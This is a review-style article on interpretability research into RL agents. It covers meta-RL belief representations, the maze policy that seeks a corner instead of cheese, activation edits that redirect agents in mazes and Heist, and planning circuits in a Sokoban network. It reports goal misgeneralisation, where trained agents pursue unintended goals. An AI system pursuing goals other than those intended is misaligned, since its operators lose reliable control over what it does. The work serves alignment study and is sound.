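An agent like RL² might store something like the table of corner probabilities, or something less tidy. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained recurrent networks with ideal learners on 14 small tasks, ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. When each pull of a bandit's arm either wins or loses, an ideal learner needs to store only the number of wins and losses for each arm.

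The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learners. To compare their memories, the researchers gave the networks and the ideal learners the same experience, then trained a second network to translate the states of one memory into those of the other. They then checked whether a translated state led to equally good behaviour.

Translating the trained network's states into the ideal learner's worked well. The reverse often worked less well, probably because the network stored unnecessary details. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the ideal learner the same counts but may leave the network in two different states, and no translation can recover which one from the counts alone. In the corner example, the unnecessary detail would be which empty corner the robot visited first.

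In the bandit tasks, the researchers could also translate the states of untrained networks into the ideal learner's quite accurately. A large random network tends to end up in a different state for every possible history, so a powerful enough translator can work out the counts from that state. Being able to read a belief from a network's memory therefore doesn't show that training put it there.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied this test to more tasks. They compared RL² with an agent whose memory, like VariBAD's, learns from predicting observations and rewards. In one task, a cart has to reach a hidden goal at one end of a track, and its only clue is a noisy reward based on its distance from the goal. Both agents did nearly as well as possible, but the prediction-trained agent's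 memory matched the ideal belief more closely in both directions.

The difference sometimes affected behaviour. In another task, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh arm gives a small reward that identifies the best arm; for example, 0.3 means arm 3. RL² learned to try the eleventh arm first but didn't use this information consistently, while the prediction-trained agent learned the best strategy. Training the memory on reward as well as prediction didn't bring it closer to the ideal belief. So reward alone can produce good behaviour without a clear record of the goal, and learning to predict makes such a record more likely.

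### A map and a direction

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the internals of a small transformer that infers a hidden reward location. The model receives a record of another agent's exploration of a new 5-by-5 grid, including any rewards, and must choose a move from a given cell. Each cell is represented by a random-looking vector, and the vectors change with every grid. They trained the model by supervised learning on the correct moves, not by reinforcement learning.

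The model did almost as well as possible once the record contained a single reward. It took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. As the record grew longer, the model's internal states formed a map of the grid, and this map changed little when the researchers removed the reward. They could also use the second of the model's three layers to read the direction from the current cell to the goal. The model did worse when they stopped that layer from using memories near the current cell or the goal, but it didn't need memories from the middle of the route.

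The model therefore seems to work out where it and the goal are, then move toward the goal. This looks like a map that serves many goals, with the current goal added separately. But the direction to the goal could also be read from the model's memories of individual moves, so the goal isn't stored in just one place.

The same kind of model solved branching mazes differently. It seemed to mark memories of moves on the path between the entrance and the reward, and to head back towards the entrance when it was anywhere else. A new goal would require new marks, so whether training separates the map from the goal may depend on the environment as well as on how much the goals vary.

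### Does practising several tasks disentangle the state?

A network has a *disentangled* representation if it stores separate features of a situation, such as horizontal and vertical position, along separate directions in its activations. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* that answering enough different questions about a situation can force a network to represent the situation's features.

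Suppose an agent takes four noisy readings of its position, each with a typical error of 0.2. Their average has a typical error of 0.1. If the agent is 84% sure that it is to the right of a certain line, the average must be about 0.1 to the right of it, since 84% corresponds to one typical error. In general,

distance from the line = (σ / √t) · Φ⁻¹(P)

where σ is the error of one reading, t is the number of readings, P is the agent's confidence, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of typical errors. A second line at a different angle fixes the other coordinate. An agent that gives the right confidence for both lines must therefore have an estimate of its position. With D features, it takes at least D such questions. Without noise the argument fails, because the agent would be certain of every answer, however far it was from the line.

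Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on situations with two features. They trained a simple decoder to read the features from the networks' activations in three quarters of the space, and tested it in the remaining quarter. It explained 96% of the variation there, compared with 97% when it was trained on the whole space.

This supports the idea that many tasks produce knowledge that new tasks can use. But the networks answered all the questions at once and took no actions, whereas a meta-reinforcement learning agent pursues one goal at a time. Vafidis and colleagues say that networks which switch between tasks according to context typically don't develop disentangled representations. Disentangling also separates features of the world from each other, which isn't the same as separating them from the goal.

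### Overwriting the inferred goal

One could say that the corner robot has a new goal in each task. One could also say that its goal is always to collect reward, and that only its belief about the reward's location changes. The mathematics behind VariBAD takes the second view. It treats the agent's belief b as part of its situation, and defines a single reward function over situations and beliefs:

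R⁺ = the average of R(s, a, s′) over the tasks that b considers possible

This turns many tasks with different rewards into one task with a fixed reward. Described this way, the agent has a fixed reward and must find out which of the original tasks it faces. But a trained agent may not store anything like b, as the clockwise robot shows.

Overwriting the variable would help distinguish the two views. Suppose the robot has found the reward in the south-east corner, and an experimenter changes the variable's probabilities to 0.97 for north-west and 0.01 for each of the other corners. The robot goes north-west and finds nothing. If the variable is a belief, the robot should update it to 1/3 for each of the other corners, search them, and return to the south-east. If it is a goal, the robot should keep going north-west even though it finds no reward there.

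Persistence would be inconclusive, however. If the experimenter sets the probability of north-west to exactly 1, the belief rules out finding that corner empty, and the update rule gives 0/0 if the agent does. A neural network would still produce an output, but its training gives little indication of what. Zintgraf and colleagues warn of a similar problem with tasks unlike those in training, where the inferred distribution may be wrong and the policy may be unable to interpret it.

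The effect should also depend on where the experimenter makes the change. In VariBAD, a change to m alone would last one step, because the encoder then recomputes m from its own memory. In PEARL, a new z would last until the end of the episode. If the experimenter kept z fixed beyond that point, the policy would no longer respond to evidence about the task, and PEARL would become an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. The same vector can thus serve as a belief or a goal, depending on whether the rest of the system can revise it.

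## A maze-solving network redirected from inside

The dispute over retargetable search concerns agents that never receive a goal as an input. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one such fixed-reward agent, a neural network that guides a mouse through mazes and was rewarded only for reaching a piece of cheese. The researchers could often send the mouse somewhere else by changing a single number inside the network.

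### Where the network came from

The network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). *Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent that learned to go right instead of looking for the coin is an example, because it still avoided enemies and obstacles. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead.

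Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. They test whether an agent's route is better explained by its heading for some goal or by its following a rule without one. By this measure, a route to the goal's old position on a small grid was almost certainly goal-directed, while an agent that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere had only a 7% probability of being goal-directed. A robot with a stored move for every cell could pass this test, so passing doesn't show that an agent contains a separate goal.

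Researchers trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes. In training, the first always had its cheese in the top-right corner, the second had it somewhere in the top-right 2-by-2 area, and so on up to 15 by 15. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the first network ignored it and went to the corner. Networks trained with larger areas found the cheese more often, but location still influenced them until the area was quite large.

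Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5-by-5 network. The first network earned exactly the same reward for going to the corner as for going to the cheese, so training couldn't favor either. In the 5-by-5 mazes, a mouse that only went to the corner would often miss the cheese. The 5-by-5 network learned to look for cheese but was still attracted to the corner.

Different parts of an agent can learn different wrong goals. In the coin game, the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level, giving the highest values to positions beside it. The actor learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked straight through it all 114 times it got there.

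### Cheese or corner

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It takes an image of the whole maze as input, outputs a move, and keeps no memory of earlier moves. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*.

They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with such a fork and tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their prediction used three distances:

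- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line
- from the fork to the cheese, in steps
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

This gave the right answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was longer. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different situations.

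The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork is more surprising, because a good planner would use only the number of steps, but it is weak evidence about how the network chooses. Leaving that distance out reduced accuracy by just 0.7 points, and in four of the 13 networks compared, a longer straight-line distance didn't make the mouse less likely to reach the cheese.

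### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called *channels*. Each channel applies one pattern detector across the whole image, so a position in its grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. In channel 55, the numbers are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. If someone moves the cheese, the positive patch moves with it. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels like this by looking through all 128.

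To test whether the mouse's behaviour depends on these channels, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the 11 channels' activations into the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying them should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as if it had moved there.

| Measure | Same cheese location | Other cheese location |
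|---|---|---|
| How often the likeliest action at the fork changed | 11% | 40% |
| Average change in action probabilities, cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities, 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row covers 200 mazes and shows that the channels strongly affect the choice between cheese and corner. The channels must also carry something besides the cheese's location, or the 11% would be close to zero. The other two rows average over every open square in 30 mazes, including many where the cheese makes no difference to the best move, which may partly explain why the effect looks so much smaller in those rows.

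### Changing one activation

To redirect the mouse, Mini and colleagues picked a square, found the matching position in channel 55, and set that one activation to 5.5 each time the network chose a move. In the successful cases, the mouse ignored the real cheese and followed the corridors to the chosen square. Heading straight for the square would have run the mouse into walls, so the edited signal must feed into something that takes the maze's layout into account.

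They scored the edit by how strongly the network favoured the direct route to the target:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where t is the number of moves on the route and pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i. For three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.74. They removed the real cheese and averaged the scores over every possible target in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. Editing channel 55 alone gave 0.647, and editing one activation in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695.

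These scores aren't success rates. A mouse with a 0.647 chance of making the correct move at each of ten steps would follow the whole direct route only 1.3% of the time. With a 0.695 chance, this rises to 2.6%. The mouse could still arrive after a few wrong moves, but the scores don't measure that. In the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's first post about this work, one of the researchers roughly estimated that in the largest mazes the edit would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

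Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits, which respond to real cheese but not to the edited channels. The edit's crudeness may also explain some of the difference. Real cheese produces a pattern of activity, while the edit sets one high number, and a 16-by-16 grid doesn't align exactly with a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares.

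### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also changed all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step. At the starting square, this just gives the activations for the same maze without cheese. Elsewhere the result is less obvious, because the activations depend on where the mouse is. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour somewhat incoherent.

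Alex Turner (2023) describes a second vector in *Maze-solving agents*. To compute it, Turner opened a path to the extreme top-right of a maze and subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this top-right vector attracted the mouse to the corner, even in some mazes where it normally stopped in a nearby dead end.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
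|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | Almost none | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right vector | The mouse is drawn to the corner | Almost none |

Together, the two effective changes made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The cheese vector also worked on the other networks Langosco and colleagues had trained, except the first, which never detoured to reach cheese.

A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. The top-right vector often worked in other mazes, but in one test, a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Padding surrounds a small maze in the network's input image, so the maze's top-right corner is nearer the middle. The vector may therefore encode a particular position rather than a general attraction to corners.

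### A belief or a motive?

The post describes channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why the channel wasn't just the network's belief about where the cheese is. The cheese is visible in the image, and when it moves, an agent's belief about its location should change while its desire for cheese stays the same. On this reading, the researchers deceived the mouse about the cheese's location without changing what it wanted.

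The results for the cheese vector support the objection. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese in that place. This explains why the vector works only in mazes with cheese nearby, and why adding it does so little, since the network already detects the cheese. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese, though in a few it did not.

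The team had two answers. The first was that a motivation has to consist of simpler parts that aren't motivations themselves. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location, so changing the place changes part of the motivation. The second was that the channels do more than represent a location, because different channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for example, had a more local effect than editing channel 55. But the team acknowledged that they didn't yet understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

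CatGoddess, a commenter, accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it may be hard to know which false belief would make it do what someone wants. Changing its values might work better, if it has a part that contains them. The team agreed and said they were more interested in how motivations form than in controlling advanced AI this way.

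On separable goals, the objection seems largely right. The edit shows that the network can use the same navigation skills to reach many places, but moving the cheese shows this too. To change the goal, an edit would have to make the mouse seek something else while it still represented the cheese's true location. These mazes contain nothing else to collect, whereas Heist, a related game that other researchers studied later, has several kinds of object.

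The test suggested for agents that infer their goal from reward is whether the agent gives up after finding nothing at the false location. That test doesn't help here either, because this network has no memory and the researchers rewrite the activation at every step, so it can't learn that the location is empty.

Belief and motive are also hard to separate in a fixed-reward agent because the reward teaches the network both what counts as a target and how to get there. Langosco and colleagues trained another mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and attributed the preference to how the agents detected the goal object. If someone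 adjusted such a detector to respond to red instead of yellow, we could describe this as changing either what the mouse sees or what it wants.

### The pull of the corner

Retargeting worked less well for squares farther from the route between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner. The edit raised the score at every distance, but distant squares had lower scores to begin with. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. It often ignores real cheese in such places too, so the edit has much the same limits as real cheese.

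"Just Retarget the Search" would be hard to apply to this network because the mouse has at least two competing attractions, to the cheese and to the top-right corner, and editing the cheese channels changes only the first. The researchers didn't find similar channels for the corner. Correcting the misgeneralisation would require making the mouse seek the cheese more or the corner less. The obvious ways to do this are to add the cheese vector or subtract the top-right vector, but neither had much effect.

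*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a post from July 2023, looked for the source of the misgeneralization in the last convolutional layer, where some channels seem to signal a direction. When the cheese is in the top-right area, high activity in channel 121 almost always means that the way to the cheese is up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the same activity often points towards the corner instead. The mouse still goes up about 95% of the time, so the later layers respond to the channel as before, even though it no longer reliably indicates the way to the cheese.

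The post then reports switching off channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. This shows the channel affects behaviour, but going up is usually a mistake in these mazes, so suppressing any signal to go up might have helped. The direction the channel gives also depends on the mouse's position and the walls, so the channel is closer to a recommended move than to a goal. The post does not explain why the channel points to the corner.

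The post offers one guess, that the network first learned to go to the corner, then learned to look for cheese, and never completely lost the first habit. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some indirect support. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent choices between pairs of objects and summarised its preferences with one score per object:

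P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An agent should therefore choose the higher-scoring object about 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point. When Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, they predicted the preferred object in the remaining pairs with 90% accuracy. The agents also continued to favour features of their first object after training on the second. An early goal can thus survive later training. Unlike the cheese-seeking mouse, however, these agents were trained on a reward that changed.

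## Heist and Sokoban: goals and plans in agents with one fixed reward

Unlike the cheese mazes, the game Heist has several objects to collect: three keys and a gem. The agent has to fetch the blue, green and red keys in that order, because each key opens a lock on the way to the next object. Easier levels have fewer keys. A study at the University of Cape Town examined how an agent trained on this game picks its next target.

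The researchers used a network with five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network. They trained it for about 800 million steps on an endless supply of new levels, and it mastered the game. They then placed it in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a different object in each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but in 93% of trials it went to the blue key first, keeping to the order it had learned even though the keys were useless.

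### One set of channels for every target

The maze network had 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. To look for similar channels in Heist, the researchers recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze, then showed the network the same walk with each of the four objects at the end.

In the later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, with no separate channel for each. Their average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way whichever object was there. The activation curves for different objects had an average correlation of 0.96 in the layer called conv3a and 0.93 in conv4a, and differed mainly in their overall level.

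If the activation level marks the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer should change where the agent goes. The table shows some results from the cross-shaped maze. Conv2a comes earlier in the network than conv4a.

| Layer | Number added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
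| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

The agent could still navigate after most of these shifts, but it more often collected nothing at the extremes. Adding or subtracting a vector for one object, which worked in the maze network, was far less effective here.

The shift needed to make the agent target a given object depends on the layer. Targeting the red key took a negative shift in conv4a but a positive one in conv2a. The gem was hard to target in either of those layers, but shifting the first layer sent the agent there in 50% of trials. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to predict which target a shift will produce.

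The test may also have a flaw. The researchers varied each object's position within its arm of the maze, but if each object always stayed in the same arm, a shift that merely made the agent favour one direction would look like a change of target.

The channels may be shared because the network had too few of them and packed several signals into each one. The researchers tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity using a larger number of features, with only a few active at once. An autoencoder could have given each object its own feature, but single features could still send the agent to several different objects, depending on how strongly the researchers activated them.

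### Marking the places still to visit

To find out why the level matters, the researchers tracked the activations through whole episodes. In some channels, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around that object jumped to nearly zero. In one channel of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. The researchers call this pattern *spatial gating*.

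They tested it by setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze. The paths stayed open, but the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the arms where they had zeroed the activations. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

The researchers describe the negative values both as marking places the agent still has to visit and as suppressing targets it should leave for later. The test fits the first description better. If negative values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should have attracted the agent to it, but the agent stayed away.

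Spatial gating may also explain why a positive shift in conv4a leads to the green key. Late in an episode there are few places left to visit, so the activations are higher. Raising them may make the network act as if it had already collected the blue key. But if so, a larger positive shift should lead to the red key, which comes next. Instead, a negative shift does, and the researchers don't know why.

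This affects whether the edit changes a goal or a belief. The objection to the maze edits was that they only gave the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was. A uniform shift can't do that, since it adds the same number everywhere and so contains no information about places. But it could give the agent a false belief about how far the game has progressed. An agent that always wants the next key in the sequence would then go to the green key without any change in what it wants. Whether the edit changes a goal or a belief, it changes a step on the way to the gem, much as overwriting one of a manager's subgoals would.

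### From target to direction

The researchers also trained linear classifiers on each layer to predict which object the agent was pursuing and which way it was about to move. The last three layers in the table are fully connected, so they combine information from the whole maze.

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 20% | 25% |
| conv2a | 97% | 43% |
| conv3a | 99% | 64% |
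| conv4a | 98% | 52% |
| fc1 | 88% | 63% |
| fc2 | 77% | 67% |
| fc3 | 20% | 21% |

The researchers conclude that the network first identifies its target and then computes how to reach it. The first column supports this, because the target is easiest to read in the convolutional layers and becomes harder to read afterwards. In the second column, however, the direction is already almost as readable in conv3a as in any later layer, so the two stages seem to overlap.

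The target can also be read from a network that has no goal slot. In Heist, the keys still on the screen determine which one comes next, so a network that detects the remaining keys already contains the information needed to identify the target.

The study covers one small network in one game, and most of these results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Spatial gating appeared in other checkpoints too, but the details of individual channels changed. The researchers also tried changing one channel at one place in the maze, and most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values more extreme than 99.9% of those that normally occur. Such edits, like the large uniform shifts, may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Setting activations to zero keeps them within the normal range, so it provides stronger evidence.

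### A network that behaves like a planner

Heist always has the same sequence of steps, so an agent can do well by learning it. Learning one sequence isn't enough in Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one careless move can make the level unsolvable. Finishing a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing it off again loses 1, and each move loses a small amount. The reward stays fixed while the layout of walls, boxes and targets changes, which is close to the experiment needed in the argument over retargetable search.

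Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels. Its memory is a grid matching the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update this memory, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move. The network has no separate world model and no built-in search procedure.

The network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An agent with an explicit world model solved 84%, and two networks designed to imitate planning algorithms solved 56% and 57%. Making the network wait a few steps before its first move raised its success on harder levels by about 5%, as one would expect if it used the time to plan. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance dropped by only 3.5% with seven.

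### Reading and changing the plan

Behaviour like this could come from a large collection of good habits, so later researchers examined the networks' internals. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar network and then trained linear classifiers on its memory of each square. One classifier predicted which way the player would next push a box off that square, if ever. Another predicted the side from which the player would next step onto it. Both did much better than classifiers given only the board.

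The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The routes often start wrong and improve within a few moves. In one level, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the route for one of them. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the classifier's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. When they edited the third layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

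Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. They also tried to read and change which box the network would push next and which target it would fill next. The table gives each classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions and has a maximum of 100. The last two columns show how often an edit changed the network's behaviour as intended. For the best-case figures, the researchers tried every alternative and counted the edit as successful if any worked.

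| What the classifier predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last row matters most for the idea of a goal slot. The edit almost never redirected the network, though it should have if the network kept its current target in one place and planned a route to it. The network seems to store routes for the whole board instead of one current destination, although a linear classifier could miss a target encoded in a more complicated way.

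### How the plan grows

Classifiers show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process through the network's weights. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in its memory store parts of paths. A high value in a "box right" channel at a given square means the network plans to push a box right from there. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

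When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The plan grows through *kernels*, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. Suppose a corridor has seven cells, with the player in cell 1, a box in cell 2 and a target in cell 7. The solution is to push right from cells 2 to 6. In a simplified version of the process, the "box right" channel fills up like this:

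| Stage | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | right | | | | right |
| One extension | right | right | | right | right |
| Two extensions | right | right | right | right | right |

One kernel extends the path forwards from the box, and another extends it backwards from the target. Other kernels add turns, but they have smaller weights, so the network tends to extend the path straight ahead when it can. If two routes compete for the same box, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

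Walls produce negative values. If cell 4 were a wall, the same kernels would spread its negative value along the path in both directions and erase the path. In a more open level, another route could then replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values at walls positive, and in one level the network planned a route straight through a wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, and 48.9% in the channels for moves coming soon. Negative values in the channels for moves coming soon also have other uses, such as settling the competition between routes.

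The researchers also found the kernels, competition between routes and both kinds of path channel in four other networks they trained from different random starting points. Parts of the process remain unexplained, including what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

Researchers had previously doubted that this was search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compared the values of several plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't. The later paper shows that the network represents competing routes at the same time, and that the strength of their activations determines which one it takes. The paper calls the network a *mesa-optimiser*, meaning a trained system that pursues an objective through its own internal reasoning.

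### What could serve another goal

The kernels contain part of a transition model. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the negative values encode that walls block it. The theorem about agents that reach many goals shows only that such information can be recovered from behaviour, but here researchers found some of it in the weights. Every route in every level uses the same kernels, so this network does well on the sharing test. A wrong weight in the kernel for pushing right could spoil routes to many targets.

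Part of that sharing comes from the design, because a convolutional network applies the same kernels at every square, but the kernels' contents were learned in training. They also worked on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. The unmodified network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide, but on larger boards its plans faded before they were complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide.

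The destinations can also be replaced, within limits. The target squares are part of the observation, but they work like a separate goal input because moving one changes where the boxes go without any retraining. Training on so many target arrangements strongly favored keeping the network's pushing skills separate from any particular destination. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about an agent whose destination never moves.

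The rule that boxes belong on targets did not vary. The network applies it by starting paths at boxes and at target-coloured squares. To line the boxes up along a wall instead, making the network detect targets there might be enough. But if the aim were to keep every box as far from the targets as possible, there is no obvious change of destination that would achieve it, and the kernels that start paths at targets would work against it.

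The penalty for each move is another part of the objective, and it is even harder to isolate. It taught the network to prefer short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of a route's length in the path channels. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects sooner. The researchers showed this by giving it a head start on two routes, 13 and 7 squares long, so that each was two squares from completion. It chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one. An engineer who wanted the agent to care less about speed would find no stored penalty to change, because the preference comes from the planning process itself.

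### Tests with other levels and other rewards

Bush and colleagues tested the network on several kinds of level it had never encountered. It still planned routes from boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes, and it replanned when a wall appeared mid-episode. It also planned in levels with no player, though it sometimes lost the plan after many steps. These results are examples without overall success rates, and the tests changed the layout but not the rules or the objective.

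None of these Sokoban studies gave a trained network a new reward or new rules of movement and tested whether its planning still worked. The nearest experiment changed the reward before training. The network often walks in circles early in a level, apparently to gain time to plan. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could also stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points for each step spent waiting, compared with 0.1 for a move. Networks with a smaller penalty for waiting stood still more and circled less, which supports the idea that the circling is useful.

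*Searching for Goals*, a blog post on a related experiment, describes retargeting the Sokoban agent as infeasible because of the nature of the environment. That seems right for goals unrelated to placing boxes, but a smaller test should be possible. Eight of the network's channels mainly represent target locations, so researchers could write a false target into them and see whether the player pushes a box there. Like the cheese edits, this would change a location but not the agent's rule.

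The post does test changed rewards on another fixed-reward agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources and making tools. Linear classifiers could predict which of several goals it was pursuing, but classifiers given only the game did just as well. Adding the classifiers' vectors to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals.

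Next, the experimenter changed weights instead, by training copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one that counted only killing cows, and transferring the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

The experimenter had to retrain a copy to find which weights to change, so this doesn't count as retargeting without retraining. Most of the new rewards were also for things the agent already had reason to do in the ordinary game. The post suggests the transferred weights strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and did not redirect any long-term planning. The experimenter found no common set of weights that could be aimed at an arbitrary goal.
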